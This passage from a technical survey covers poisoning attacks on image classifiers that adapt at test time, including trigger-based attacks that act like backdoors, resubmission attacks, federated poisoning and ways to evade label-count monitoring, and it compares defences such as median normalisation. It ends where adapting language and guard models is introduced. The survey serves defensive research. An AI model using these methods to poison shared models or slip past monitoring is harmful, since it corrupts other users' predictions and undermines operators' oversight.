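| DUA | Running mean and variance | Random noise added | 10 | From 76.20% to 41.83% on ordinary CIFAR-100 images |
| Tent | γ and β | High-entropy predictions | 8,000 | Down 12.5 points in fog, 15.2 at low contrast (CIFAR-10) |
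| RPL | γ and β | Same as for Tent | 8,000 | Down 7.7 points in fog, 10.1 at low contrast (CIFAR-10) |

The ten-image result is the best known of these. Cong and colleagues attribute it to TTT in their introduction, but their detailed results show that the attack targeted a ResNet-50 using DUA. The attack needed no surrogate because the poisoned images were ordinary pictures with random noise added.

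DUA's update explains how so few images could matter. It blends the running mean with the mean of each new image, expanded into a small batch of altered copies:

μ_new = (1 − a)·μ_old + a·μ_image

The weight a starts at about 0.1 and decreases towards 0.005 as more images arrive. With these settings, the first ten images together supply more than half of the running mean. The model adapted to noise and was then tested on clean pictures. A harmless user with a faulty camera might cause similar damage, so the result reflects DUA's sensitivity to its first few inputs as much as the attacker's skill.

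Cong and colleagues consider TTT the easiest of the four to attack, because its gradient steps change the whole feature extractor. The DUA result shows that the size of each update matters as well as the number of parameters. Tent and RPL were harder to attack, and the losses in the table required 40 full batches of 200 poisoned images. Both methods recompute their statistics from every new batch, so lasting damage can build up only in γ and β. RPL's loss function also varies less between inputs, so RPL gains less from useful images and is harmed less by poisoned ones.

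Poisoned images usually arrive mixed with harmless ones, which weakens the attack. When half of 100 incoming images were poisoned, TTT's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 88.5%, compared with 93.4% when none were. When 20% of the images were poisoned, Tent's accuracy fell by 2.9 points on ordinary images and 11.6 points on low-contrast ones.

Wu and colleagues attacked TTT in an even simpler way, by turning ordinary photographs upside down. The rotation task treats every incoming picture as upright, so an upside-down one trains the model on wrong answers. When 20% of the images were upside down, the error on the others rose from 14.5% to 25.4%. The network used group normalisation instead of batch statistics, so the harm came from the gradient steps alone.

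### Whether the damage fades

Later clean images can undo much of the damage. When Cong and colleagues sent a DUA model 500 poisoned images followed by 500 clean ones, its accuracy on blurred CIFAR-10 images was 66.17%. With only 50 poisoned images first, it was 66.60%. When the poisoned images came after the clean ones, accuracy was 44.43%, below the frozen baseline's 58.10%.

The update rule also explains this recovery. By then each new image has a weight of about 0.005, so after 500 clean images the earlier statistics keep a weight of about 8% (0.995⁵⁰⁰). Cong and colleagues saw the same general pattern with the other three methods. They called recovery "inevitable" and left the question of irreversible damage to future work.

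However, damage can happen much faster than improvement. TTT gained 8.5 points from 5,000 clean images and then lost 22.6 points to 100 poisoned ones. A self-driving car or medical system could make a serious mistake long before it recovered.

The recovery tests also favoured the model, because the attacker stopped and the clean images had the same corruption as the test images. When Cong and colleagues adapted models to one corruption and tested them on another, the clean images sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. An attacker who keeps going may do more damage. *R.I.P* (2024) describes an attacker with no access to the model's internals who repeatedly resubmits images the model has mislabelled, until the model collapses. Cong and colleagues' results therefore give reason to expect recovery from a short attack, but not from a sustained one.

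### Redirecting only marked images

A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave only when an input carries a particular mark, called a trigger. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that produced similar behaviour in a clean model while it was in use.

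Their attacker chooses a trigger, such as small patches in the corners of an image or a faint striped pattern. The trigger gets into other users' images from outside the system, for example as a sticker on an object they photograph. The attacker also submits poisoned images to the shared model. These are meant to make the model give the attacker's chosen label to any image with the trigger in the same batch, whatever that image shows. The attacker has a copy of the original model but does not know the adaptation method, the updated weights or other users' images.

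The attack balances two losses. One is low when images with the trigger receive the attacker's label. The other measures how much the attack changes predictions on ordinary images. Lowering one usually raised the other, and their gradients conflicted in 99.9% of optimisation steps. Adding the losses together gave a success rate of 37.7% on CIFAR-10-C. When Nguyen and Nguyen gave priority to the first loss, the success rate rose to 91.0%. Across three datasets, five adaptation methods and two triggers, it ranged from 67% to 97%. Without the attack, images with the trigger received the attacker's label less than 4% of the time.

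This attack is harder to notice than a general fall in accuracy. An operator has no correct labels for live inputs, so they cannot measure accuracy directly, but they can count how often the model predicts each class. Earlier targeted attacks also make the model give the attacker's label to similar images without the trigger, so that label becomes suspiciously common. Nguyen and Nguyen measured the KL divergence between the distributions of predicted labels with and without an attack, which is zero when the two are identical. It was 0.006 for their attack and over 0.03 for an earlier one. Testing the model on a set of labelled images would probably not reveal the attack either, because those images would not carry the trigger.

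Other measures give weaker evidence that the attack is stealthy. Nguyen and Nguyen also tracked the entropy of the predictions and how often the model changed its answer when an image was slightly altered. On CIFAR-10-C, their method shifted both about as much as a version that ignored stealth, so an operator who monitored these signals might notice something wrong. Similar label counts also do not prove that individual predictions stayed the same, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

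The attacker also needs a large share of the traffic. In the main tests, half of each batch was poisoned. Average success was about 60% when the share varied between 10% and 50% from batch to batch, and it was about 38% when the share was usually near 10%. The effect works through the batch's shared mean and variance, so it depends on poisoned images being in the same batch as the image with the trigger, unlike an ordinary backdoor.

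## How much damage is possible under realistic access

The strength of an attack depends heavily on what the experimenter lets the attacker know and control. For most operators, an attack that needs a malicious insider is less worrying than one any customer could carry out. Two papers from the same 2025 conference tested attacks under more realistic conditions and appear to reach conflicting conclusions.

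### Six assumptions about access

Most of the differences between experiments come down to six assumptions:

- Access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can read the current weights, including every update so far. With grey-box access, they have the released model, often a public download, but not the updated versions. With black-box access, they see only the model's answers. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. For example, *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* calls Cong and colleagues' attack grey-box, while *R.I.P* calls it white-box.
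- Sight of other users' inputs. An attacker who can see the rest of a batch can tailor the poisoned images to it.
- Labels. Some attacks need the correct labels of other people's images, which even the operator lacks. Attackers can label their own images by looking at them.
- Order of arrival. Poisoned images may arrive before anyone else uses the model, in batches between those of other users, or in the same batch as the images they are meant to affect.
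- Share of the stream. Experiments range from a few per cent to nearly all of the incoming images.
- Limits on altering an image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the common limit of 8/255 is about 0.03. Some experiments allow 0.3 or set no limit.

### An attacker who sees only their own images

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues reject three assumptions in earlier work. They argue that attackers cannot normally read the current weights, because the updates happen on the operator's servers. They also argue that cloud services do not show users each other's inputs, and that attackers cannot count on sending all their poisoned images before adaptation begins.

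Their attacker starts with a local copy of the released model and, after each poisoned batch, trains this surrogate to match the probabilities that the real model returned. This makes up for most of the missing access. In one comparison on CIFAR-10-C, the average error of Tent, EATA and SAR was 27.7% when the attacker crafted images on the released model, 42.0% with the surrogate and 45.5% with the real model's weights. Hiding those weights therefore offers little protection if the service returns full probabilities.

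The poison also has to affect images in other batches. The paper's formal description puts poisoned and benign images in one batch, but its appendix describes poisoned batches placed between benign ones. With separate batches, the attacker cannot distort the statistics that normalise other people's images, and can do damage only by changing the learned weights. Su and colleagues found that poisoned images often had very different internal features from benign ones, which limited their effect on other images. When they added a penalty to keep the features similar, the average error under one attack rose from 20.0% to 42.0%.

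The two attack objectives target different update rules. The high-entropy objective targets rules such as Tent, which learn from every image. It pushes the probability of the correct class towards zero and spreads the rest evenly, so with ten classes each wrong one gets about 11%. The model is then uncertain and its top guess is wrong. The low-entropy objective targets rules that skip uncertain images. It makes the model confident in a wrong class, and it pairs each true class with a different wrong one because some rules give less weight to images from an overrepresented class.

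The table gives the error on other users' CIFAR-10-C images at the highest corruption severity, with half the stream poisoned. Su and colleagues adapted the two earlier attacks to their own rules for what an attacker can access. The table also includes two methods not yet described. TTAC aligns the features of incoming images with those of the training data, and ROID keeps blending the updated weights with the original ones.

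| Method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack | Cong and colleagues' attack | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 43.8% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Tent | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 21.9% | 22.4% | 52.0% | 72.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 18.6% | 17.8% | 34.0% | 18.7% |
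| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% | 17.5% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% | 17.0% |

Su and colleagues' attacks roughly doubled the average error of the seven adaptive methods, from 18.3% to about 36%. The earlier attacks had raised it to only 20.1% and 21.7%, which led Su and colleagues to conclude that adaptation methods are "more robust than previously believed". That conclusion holds for the earlier attacks and for some update rules, particularly CoTTA and ROID, but not for adaptation in general.

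Adapting was still worthwhile only when it beat the frozen model. Tent and RPL did worse than the frozen model under both new attacks, and EATA did worse under the low-entropy one. The other four methods kept at least part of their advantage. On CIFAR-100-C, SAR's error rose from 31.6% to 56.1%, compared with 46.2% for the frozen model. On ImageNet-C, every method tested still had a lower error than the frozen model's 82.1%, although Tent's reached 78.0%.

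Some of these test conditions favoured the attacker, who controlled half the stream and could change each pixel by up to 0.3. When only 10% of the stream was poisoned, the stronger attack on each method raised Tent's error from 20.7% to 39.2%, EATA's from 18.0% to 22.2% and SAR's from 19.0% to 19.9%. The comparison put Wu and colleagues' attack at a disadvantage, because that attack relies on distorting the statistics of a shared batch and the adapted version used half of the attacker's images as stand-ins for other people's. Its weak results therefore provide little evidence about systems that mix several users' images in one batch.

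### An attack that needs no labels

Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, object to a different assumption, that the attacker knows the correct labels of other people's images. Wu and colleagues' indiscriminate attack uses those labels, but even an insider would see only the model's predictions. When Rifat and colleagues used the predictions instead, the attack almost stopped working. On CIFAR-10-C it raised Tent's error from 19.7% to only 20.7%, compared with 33.6% with the correct labels. They attribute this to errors in the predictions, but about 80% of the predictions were right, so such a large difference is surprising.

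Their own method, the Feature Collapse Attack, targets the model's internal features. In a well-trained classifier, images of the same class have similar features that cluster around a class average, and the model in effect picks the class with the nearest average. The attack is designed so that the update moves the features of other people's images away from their nearest class average, towards the average of the whole batch, and away from their previous positions. The attacker doesn't need correct labels for any of this. The last goal contributed most, raising Tent's error to 33.1% on its own, compared with 38.0% for all three together.

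In the main tests, the attacker controlled 20% of a batch of 200, could change each pixel by at most 8/255, and could read the current weights. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack raised the error of five adaptation methods from 20–23% to 37–40%. For Tent and recomputed statistics, the resulting error was over four points higher than under Wu and colleagues' attack, which used correct labels. On CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, the two attacks produced errors within two points of each other. Tent's error on ImageNet-C rose from 42.3% to 50.6%. Even an attacker with 5% of the batch raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C by about five points.

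Most existing defences, including filtering out uncertain images and replacing batch means with medians, barely reduced the damage. The exception was starting from a model already trained to withstand altered images.

However, the attacker needs to see the other images in the batch to measure the attack's success on them. Nguyen and Nguyen list the attack as needing no access to user data, but the published algorithm takes the whole batch as input.

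### Where the two papers conflict

Both papers used CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, as did Wu and colleagues, but most other conditions differed. The errors in the last three rows are for CIFAR-10-C, before and after an attack that poisoned 20% of the images. For Su and colleagues, the errors are from the more damaging of the two new attacks.

| | Wu and colleagues | Su and colleagues | Rifat and colleagues |
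|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Current weights | Released model, returned probabilities | Current weights, or released model only |
| Other users' images | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
| Labels needed | Other users' (indiscriminate attack) | Attacker's own | None |
| Position of poison | Same batch | Separate batches | Same batch |
| Main attacker share | 2.5–20% | 50% | 20% |
| Pixel limit | None in main tests | 0.3 | 8/255 |
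| Corruption severity | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | All five (CIFAR), 3 (ImageNet-C) |
| Update rules | Recomputed statistics, Tent, four pseudo-label rules | Tent, RPL, EATA, TTAC, SAR, CoTTA, ROID | Recomputed statistics, Tent, EATA, SAR, SoTTA |
| Tent | 10.5% → 27.0% | 20.4% → 62.2% | 19.7% → 38.0% |
| EATA | Not in main tests | 17.8% → 28.3% | 23.1% → 40.2% |
| SAR | Not in main tests | 18.9% → 21.3% | 19.7% → 37.3% |

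SAR's error rose by 2.4 points in Su and colleagues' tests and by 17.6 points in Rifat and colleagues', even though Rifat and colleagues allowed much smaller changes to each pixel. The difference is probably due to the position of the poisoned images. SAR protects its weights by skipping uncertain images and updating cautiously, but it still normalises each batch with statistics that include any poisoned images in it. Tent's weights have no such protection, so poisoned batches can do lasting damage.

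Su and colleagues mostly measure damage that the weights carry from one batch to the next, while Rifat and colleagues mostly measure harm to people who share a batch with the attacker. Both found that an attacker gains little from access to the current weights. Rifat and colleagues' attack usually lost about two points when the attacker had only the released model. They tested neither CoTTA nor ROID, so their results do not contradict the finding that both methods are robust.

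The disagreement is about whether an attacker could see other users' images. Su and colleagues assume an attacker could not, which is more plausible for an ordinary cloud service. Shared batches are still not safe, because Nguyen and Nguyen's trigger attack also worked without access to those images.

### Attackers who see only the predicted label

The resubmission attack in *R.I.P*, by Hoang, Vo and Do, requires only a set of labelled images, which the attacker uses to find those from a chosen class that the model misclassifies. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model or have to alter any images.

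The attack exploits methods that train on randomly altered copies of each image. If the model labels a cat as a dog, it may also learn to label the altered copies as dogs. The copies differ slightly from the original, so the update extends the dog category to include more cats, which gives the attacker more mistakes to resubmit. In a small simulation, the classifier collapsed only when the attacker both resubmitted mistakes and targeted a model that trained on altered copies. Without the copies, the boundary between the classes moved, but the model did not fully collapse.

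Hoang, Vo and Do attacked seven methods for 500 batches of 64 images each. The table gives the error with and without the attack. These figures are averages over the whole run, so they understate the final error where the error was still rising.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 72.9% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| PeTTA | 33.9% → 47.0% | 36.3% → 46.2% | 74.4% → 81.7% |
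| RoTTA | 44.9% → 58.7% | 37.5% → 53.5% | 81.1% → 82.4% |
| ROID | 28.4% → 37.2% | 28.9% → 47.3% | 70.6% → 75.4% |
| TRIBE | 45.4% → 55.0% | 36.1% → 56.9% | 77.4% → 79.8% |
| CoTTA | 31.1% → 34.2% | 42.6% → 43.8% | 75.2% → 75.9% |
| RMT | 28.7% → 35.0% | 33.7% → 41.6% | 71.8% → 75.0% |
| EATA | 29.5% → 34.9% | 29.3% → 42.5% | 75.7% → 75.7% |

Under attack, every method still beat the frozen model on CIFAR-10-C, but none did on CIFAR-100-C. PeTTA and RoTTA, both designed for stability over long streams, had the largest increases in error on CIFAR-10-C. Hoang, Vo and Do single out CoTTA and EATA as the most resilient. They point out that EATA does not train on altered copies and that CoTTA takes its pseudo-labels from the teacher, which updates more slowly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because EATA's error still rose by 13 points on CIFAR-100-C.

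Training on altered copies has the opposite effect against Su and colleagues' attacks, where it made a model much more robust, probably because random changes disrupt carefully crafted noise. A designer who adds this training to protect against their attacks may therefore make the other attack easier.

This attacker needs little knowledge but a lot of access to the stream. The 500 batches contain 32,000 images, and Hoang, Vo and Do acknowledge that the attack occupies the stream for a long time. They do not report how well it works when other users' images arrive in between.

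### Poison that spreads between devices

In federated learning, many devices improve a shared model without sending their data to a central server. With test-time adaptation, each device updates the model on its own incoming images and sends back the change in weights, Δθ. The server combines the changes and sends out the result:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η Σ w(i)Δθ(i)

Here w(i) is device i's share of the data, and η scales the combined change. A poisoned update can therefore reach people who never share a batch with the attacker.

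*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) adapts Su and colleagues' attack to this setting. The attacker sees each new version of the shared model but not the other devices' images or updates. In the main tests, five of ten devices were malicious and poisoned half of their images, so about a quarter of all images were poisoned.

On CIFAR-100-C, the attack reduced accuracy on the honest devices from 68.1% to 55.2% with Tent and from 65.9% to 50.7% with CoTTA. The frozen model's accuracy on those devices was 53.2%, which is 2.0 points below Tent under attack and 2.5 points above CoTTA. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack reduced accuracy by 3.2 points with Tent and 6.8 points with CoTTA.

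Poison spreading between devices caused only part of this loss. Iftee and colleagues also ran the test without sharing updates, so the poison could not reach honest devices. Accuracy with CoTTA was still 4.5 points lower in the attack run on CIFAR-100-C and 3.3 points lower on CIFAR-10-C. One possible reason is that the clean figures cover all ten devices and the attack figures only the five honest ones. Subtracting these differences leaves a loss of about 11 or 12 points on CIFAR-100-C and 3 or 4 on CIFAR-10-C, for both Tent and CoTTA.

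The attacker's choice of objective mattered more than access to the weights. With Tent on CIFAR-100-C, the low-entropy attack left honest devices at about 67% accuracy, roughly the same as with no sharing. The high-entropy attack did reduce accuracy, and giving the attacker white-box access reduced it by only another 0.6 points.

Four ways of combining the updates, all meant to handle differences between devices' data, gave nearly identical results. Iftee and colleagues did not test combination rules designed to limit malicious updates, so the results show how far poison spreads when the server has no such defense.

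## Defences for adapting image classifiers and what they guarantee

Poisoned images distort the statistics used to normalise the rest of their batch, and they change the weights that the model applies to later batches. A defence against one of these harms may have no effect on the other. A defence can filter out suspicious images before the update, use statistics during the update that a few extreme values cannot distort, or average, restore or reset the weights afterwards.

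### Filtering images before the update

EATA skips images whose predictions have high entropy. SoTTA, a 2023 method that also smooths its batch statistics, skips images whose top class has a low probability. Both filters catch a harmful image only if the model is uncertain about it.

Attackers can easily violate that assumption. When Park and colleagues poisoned 20% of each batch, at least 15% of the images that passed the two filters were poisoned. The poisoned images tended to have low entropy, meaning the model was confident about them. Rifat and colleagues saw the same pattern with their own attack. Nguyen and Nguyen found that their poisoned images had lower entropy than ordinary ones, because their attack optimises for confident predictions.

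Filtering out uncertain images helps against attacks that rely on them. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* reports a test on CIFAR-10-C with half the stream poisoned. Under the high-entropy attack, plain entropy minimisation had an error of 73.9%. Adding a strict threshold, which admits only images the model is about 98% sure of, reduced the error to 35.9%. Under the low-entropy attack, the same threshold reduced the error only from 54.1% to 46.2%, still above the frozen baseline's 43.8%.

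Filters like these protect only the weights, because the skipped images still count towards the batch statistics. An operator could exclude them from the statistics by running only the remaining images through the network a second time, but this takes more computation.

### Replacing the batch mean with the median

Park and colleagues designed median batch normalisation (MedBN) to protect the statistics themselves. For each channel, the layer collects the values z from every position in every image of the batch and computes

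η = median(z), then ρ² = mean((z − η)²)

It normalises each value as (z − η)/ρ, then applies the learned scale and shift as usual. The change needs no retraining and works with any update rule that uses batch normalisation.

In the earlier example of seven ordinary values and a crafted 9, the median stays at 1, while the mean moves to 2. The crafted value still raises the scale from 0.76 to 2.92, because ρ² is an average, so an image with the value 2 normalises to 0.34 instead of 1.32. Ordinary batch normalisation would give that image 0, so MedBN keeps some of the difference the attacker wanted to erase between images.

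Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to move an estimate as far as they like. A single value is enough to move the mean this way, while the median requires about half of the values. If attackers control fewer than half, the median stays within the range of the benign values, because if it were above or below all of them, more than half of all values would lie on one side of it.

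Suppose an attacker adds six values of 100 to the seven benign ones. The median becomes 2, the largest benign value. With eight such values, it becomes 100. The theorem therefore limits how far a minority can move the median, but a large minority can still move it to the edge of the benign range.

Park and colleagues measured a similar gradual weakening. They ran targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C against a model that only recomputes its statistics. With MedBN, the attacks succeeded in 7.1% of trials when 5% of the batch was poisoned, 19.2% when 20% was poisoned, and 38.3% when 40% was poisoned, the largest share they tested. With ordinary batch normalisation, the rates were 21.6%, 84.0% and 99.5%.

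The next table gives their results on ImageNet-C with 10% of each batch poisoned. Each cell lists the figure for ordinary batch normalisation first, then the one for MedBN. The attacker could read the current weights, see other people's images and labels, and change pixels without limit.

| Method | Success of targeted attack | Error under indiscriminate attack | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
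| Recomputed statistics only | 97.8% → 0.4% | 81.5% → 69.7% | 66.6% → 69.6% |
| Tent | 91.5% → 0.4% | 72.8% → 68.0% | 61.1% → 68.4% |
| EATA without its weight penalty | 94.5% → 0.4% | 74.2% → 68.5% | 59.1% → 66.2% |
| SAR | 64.5% → 0.4% | 77.7% → 69.5% | 62.1% → 66.7% |
| SoTTA | 15.3% → 0.8% | 66.1% → 64.2% | 60.9% → 64.4% |
| Smoothed statistics | 11.0% → 0.3% | 73.2% → 70.2% | 68.4% → 70.2% |

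MedBN almost eliminated these targeted attacks. It helped less against indiscriminate attacks, and it raised the error when nobody attacked. With Tent on ImageNet-C, it raised the error by 7.3 points without an attack and lowered it by 4.8 points under one, so it lowers the average error only if attackers poison more than about 60% of batches. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised the error by only 0.4 points without an attack and lowered it by 7.8 points under one, so the threshold is about 5%. An operator who mainly fears targeted attacks might accept the higher error without an attack in either case.

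MedBN also worked in a test on semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image. It reduced the success rate of a targeted attack from 69.2% to zero when one image in each batch of three was poisoned.

Park and colleagues tried to fix the inflated scale by replacing ρ with the median of |z − η|, known as the median absolute deviation. In the eight-value example, this scale is 1 with or without the crafted value. The change cut the success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C to 2.9%, but with no attack it raised the error on ImageNet-C to 85.1%, worse than the roughly 82% of a model that never adapts.

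### Smoothing the statistics

DUA and some other methods built for ordinary drift keep a running average of the statistics, starting from the training values. If the old mean has a weight of 0.8, a poisoned batch moves the mean only a fifth as far as it otherwise would. In Park and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C, smoothing alone cut the success rate of targeted attacks on recomputed statistics from 97.8% to 11.0%. Without an attack, it raised the error by 1.7 points, less than MedBN did. Unlike the median, a smoothed mean has no fixed limit on how far an attacker can move it, because the attacker can compensate for the smoothing by moving the batch mean further.

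Rifat and colleagues found a smaller benefit from a similar method, which mixes the training statistics with those of the batch. On CIFAR-10-C, their attack raised the classifier's error with recomputed statistics from 20.0% to 38.9%. Giving the training statistics a weight of 0.8 reduced the error to 34.2%. They also note that too much weight on the training statistics hinders adaptation, and that the best weight differs between methods.

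The two papers disagree about SoTTA as well. Both tested Wu and colleagues' indiscriminate attack on CIFAR-10-C with 40 poisoned images in a batch of 200. Park and colleagues measured an error of 20.4% for SoTTA and 31.0% for recomputed statistics, while Rifat and colleagues measured 34.4% and 34.1%. Smoothing may explain much of the difference, because Rifat and colleagues appear to have tested SoTTA without it. Their main figure for SoTTA under their own attack is identical to the one they report with no weight on the training statistics.

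SoTTA also uses SAR's protection against large, noisy gradients. This protection does little against poisoned images, which often have small gradients. Rifat and colleagues found that the gradients of poisoned images resembled those of ordinary images.

### Averaging, restoring and resetting the weights

Su and colleagues added protections one after another to plain entropy minimisation. The table gives the error on other users' CIFAR-10-C images when half the stream is poisoned. "Altered copies" means training the model to give the same prediction for an image and a randomly changed copy of it.

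| Protections | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Entropy threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Threshold and altered copies | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Threshold, altered copies and averaged weights | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All of these and random restoration | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Random restoration only | 29.7% | 50.7% |
| Frozen baseline | 43.8% | 43.8% |

The combination of a threshold, altered copies and averaged weights kept the error close to Tent's 19.7% without an attack. Random restoration helped on its own but added nothing to that combination. Altered copies produced the largest drop in error under the low-entropy attack, although the order in which the defences were added may have affected this. Averaging was added last, when little error was left to remove, so the table does not show how well it works alone.

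These results need some caution because Su and colleagues did not design either attack to defeat altered copies or averaging. They used separate batches, so they did not test for harm through shared statistics. Altered copies also help the resubmission attack in *R.I.P*.

Nguyen and Nguyen tested their trigger attack against CoTTA, which averages its weights. The attack succeeded about 13% of the time, compared with 79–96% against five methods that do not average their weights. When they blurred, cropped or flipped the poisoned images, the success rate against CoTTA rose to about 41%. They attribute the increase to more consistent gradients, which build up in the averaged weights instead of cancelling out. They did not optimise the attack against averaging, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

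Restoring weights to their original values limits how long the effects of a poisoned batch last. CoTTA restores 1% of weights per step, so about half of the weights that a poisoned batch changed are restored after 69 steps. A full reset removes all the damage at once. Rifat and colleagues argue that frequent resets would neutralise attacks that need many consecutive batches, such as Cong and colleagues', but they did not test this. An attacker can start again after each reset, and neither resets nor restoration protects users whose images share a batch with the poisoned ones.

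### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence may appear to work only because it interferes with the attack used to test it. Most attacks on image classifiers use gradients to decide how to change each pixel. If a defence makes the gradients uninformative, these attacks fail even though harmful images still exist and an attacker could find them another way. To rule out this problem, called gradient masking, researchers need to test against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

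*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine defences that adapt to each test input. Seven change the input to remove the attacker's alterations, and two change the model's internal computation. All nine defend against evasion, so the results do not measure robustness to poisoning.

The table gives the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that the model still labelled correctly. The last column shows how many times longer the defended model took to classify an image than the frozen one.

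| What the defence does | Originally reported | Re-evaluated | Frozen model | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that settles into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects internal activations | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Lowers confidence in every class | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the first guess | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Makes predictions for altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
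| Applies a single learned correction step | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Removes signs of an attack found by a detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores natural image structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Every defence was weaker than originally reported, and four did worse than the frozen model they were meant to improve. Removing noise with a generative model helped a model that had no resistance of its own, but frozen models trained on attacked images did much better and needed no extra running time.

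The defence that raises the model's confidence in its first prediction is a clear case of gradient masking. It flattens the loss, which leaves gradient-based attacks little gradient to use, but it doesn't change the prediction, so it cannot make the model harder to fool. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted labels, accuracy fell to 66.6% with or without the defence.

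Some of the original evaluations also had a simpler flaw. Researchers used a standard software tool to craft attacks on the frozen model, then tested them on the defended one. When an attack failed on the frozen model, the tool returned the original image, so many of the supposed attacks were unaltered images. Using properly altered images instead reduced the measured accuracy of the defence with the stable layer from 60.9% to 52.2%.

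Croce and colleagues recommend several kinds of test, including attacks crafted on the undefended model. Changing one value in a channel does not move the median unless that value is in the middle, so MedBN's gradients are of little use to an attacker. Later studies by Rifat and colleagues and by Nguyen and Nguyen avoided this problem by crafting images on a model with ordinary batch normalisation and sending them to one with MedBN. Rifat and colleagues found MedBN largely ineffective against these images, and Nguyen and Nguyen's attack succeeded about 80% of the time.

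Rifat and colleagues' result counts more against MedBN because they poisoned only 20% of each batch, whereas Nguyen and Nguyen's main tests poisoned half, where the theorem no longer applies. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which bounds the median in each channel. A network has many channels, and small shifts in many of them can add up to a wrong label. Attackers can also still manipulate the scale.

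Park and colleagues tested their own adaptive attack, which kept the median of the poisoned images close to that of the benign ones. Against Tent with MedBN, it succeeded in 7.5% of trials, compared with 18.4% for their standard attack. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the standard attack, so the lower figure is a sign that the adaptive attack was weak.

### What theory can guarantee

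Experiments can expose a weak defence but cannot prove that one is strong, because a better attack may exist. Evaluation is harder when the model learns from its test inputs, an approach called transductive learning. Chen and colleagues analysed such defences in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2022). According to Croce and colleagues, these defences depend on several test inputs and sometimes train on them jointly with the original training data. The attacker has no fixed model to target, because changing the inputs also changes the model. To test such a defence fairly, evaluators must search for inputs that still cause errors after the model has learned from them, which is the same two-level problem as in poisoning.

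Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved a guarantee that holds for any test inputs, even those chosen by an attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the system. Their algorithm takes labelled training examples from a distribution P and the unlabelled test inputs, and produces a classifier that can abstain. This classifier is guaranteed to make few errors on the test inputs and to abstain on few inputs drawn from P.

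A simple case shows why the classifier must be able to abstain. Suppose the correct rule labels a number "yes" if it is within some unknown interval, and all the training examples are between 3 and 4 and labelled "yes". A test input of 3.5 is probably safe to label. An input of 10 could be inside or outside the interval, and more examples between 3 and 4 would not show which. If the attacker sends only inputs like 10, a classifier that cannot abstain can only guess.

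The guarantee requires that the correct rule belong to a class with bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, because no interval can include two points and exclude a third between them. Large neural networks have such high VC dimensions that guarantees of this type are usually too weak to be useful. The algorithm is efficient only if there is an efficient way to find the rule in the class that best fits a set of labelled examples. It also needs the original training data, which many adaptation methods don't use.

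Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee limits abstentions only on inputs from P, which is its most serious gap for test-time adaptation. If P consists of clear photographs, the classifier can satisfy the guarantee and still abstain on all foggy ones, the images that adaptation is supposed to help with.

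## How language models change their weights during use

An image classifier that adapts without labels has to learn from its own predictions or from a side task, such as identifying how an image was rotated. A language model can continue its original training on next-token prediction because the text itself provides the labels, which means that whoever writes the text also controls the labels.

The main designs differ in what they train on, what they change and how long the change lasts:

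| Design | Text it trains on | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from requests | Users' questions | Adapter | Across requests |
| Learning from worked examples | Solved examples in the request | Adapter | One task |
| Compressing long contexts | The document the model is reading | Some of the main weights | One document |
| Agents that learn as they work | The agent's recent steps or a summary | Adapter | One task |
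| Self-written training data | The model's own notes on a new text | Adapter | Indefinitely |

The same designs can update a guard model, since many guard models are themselves language models.

### Next-token loss and perplexity

For a text of n tokens, the next-token loss is

ℓ(x; θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1); θ)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^ℓ. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. The loss is 2.08 and the perplexity is 8, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

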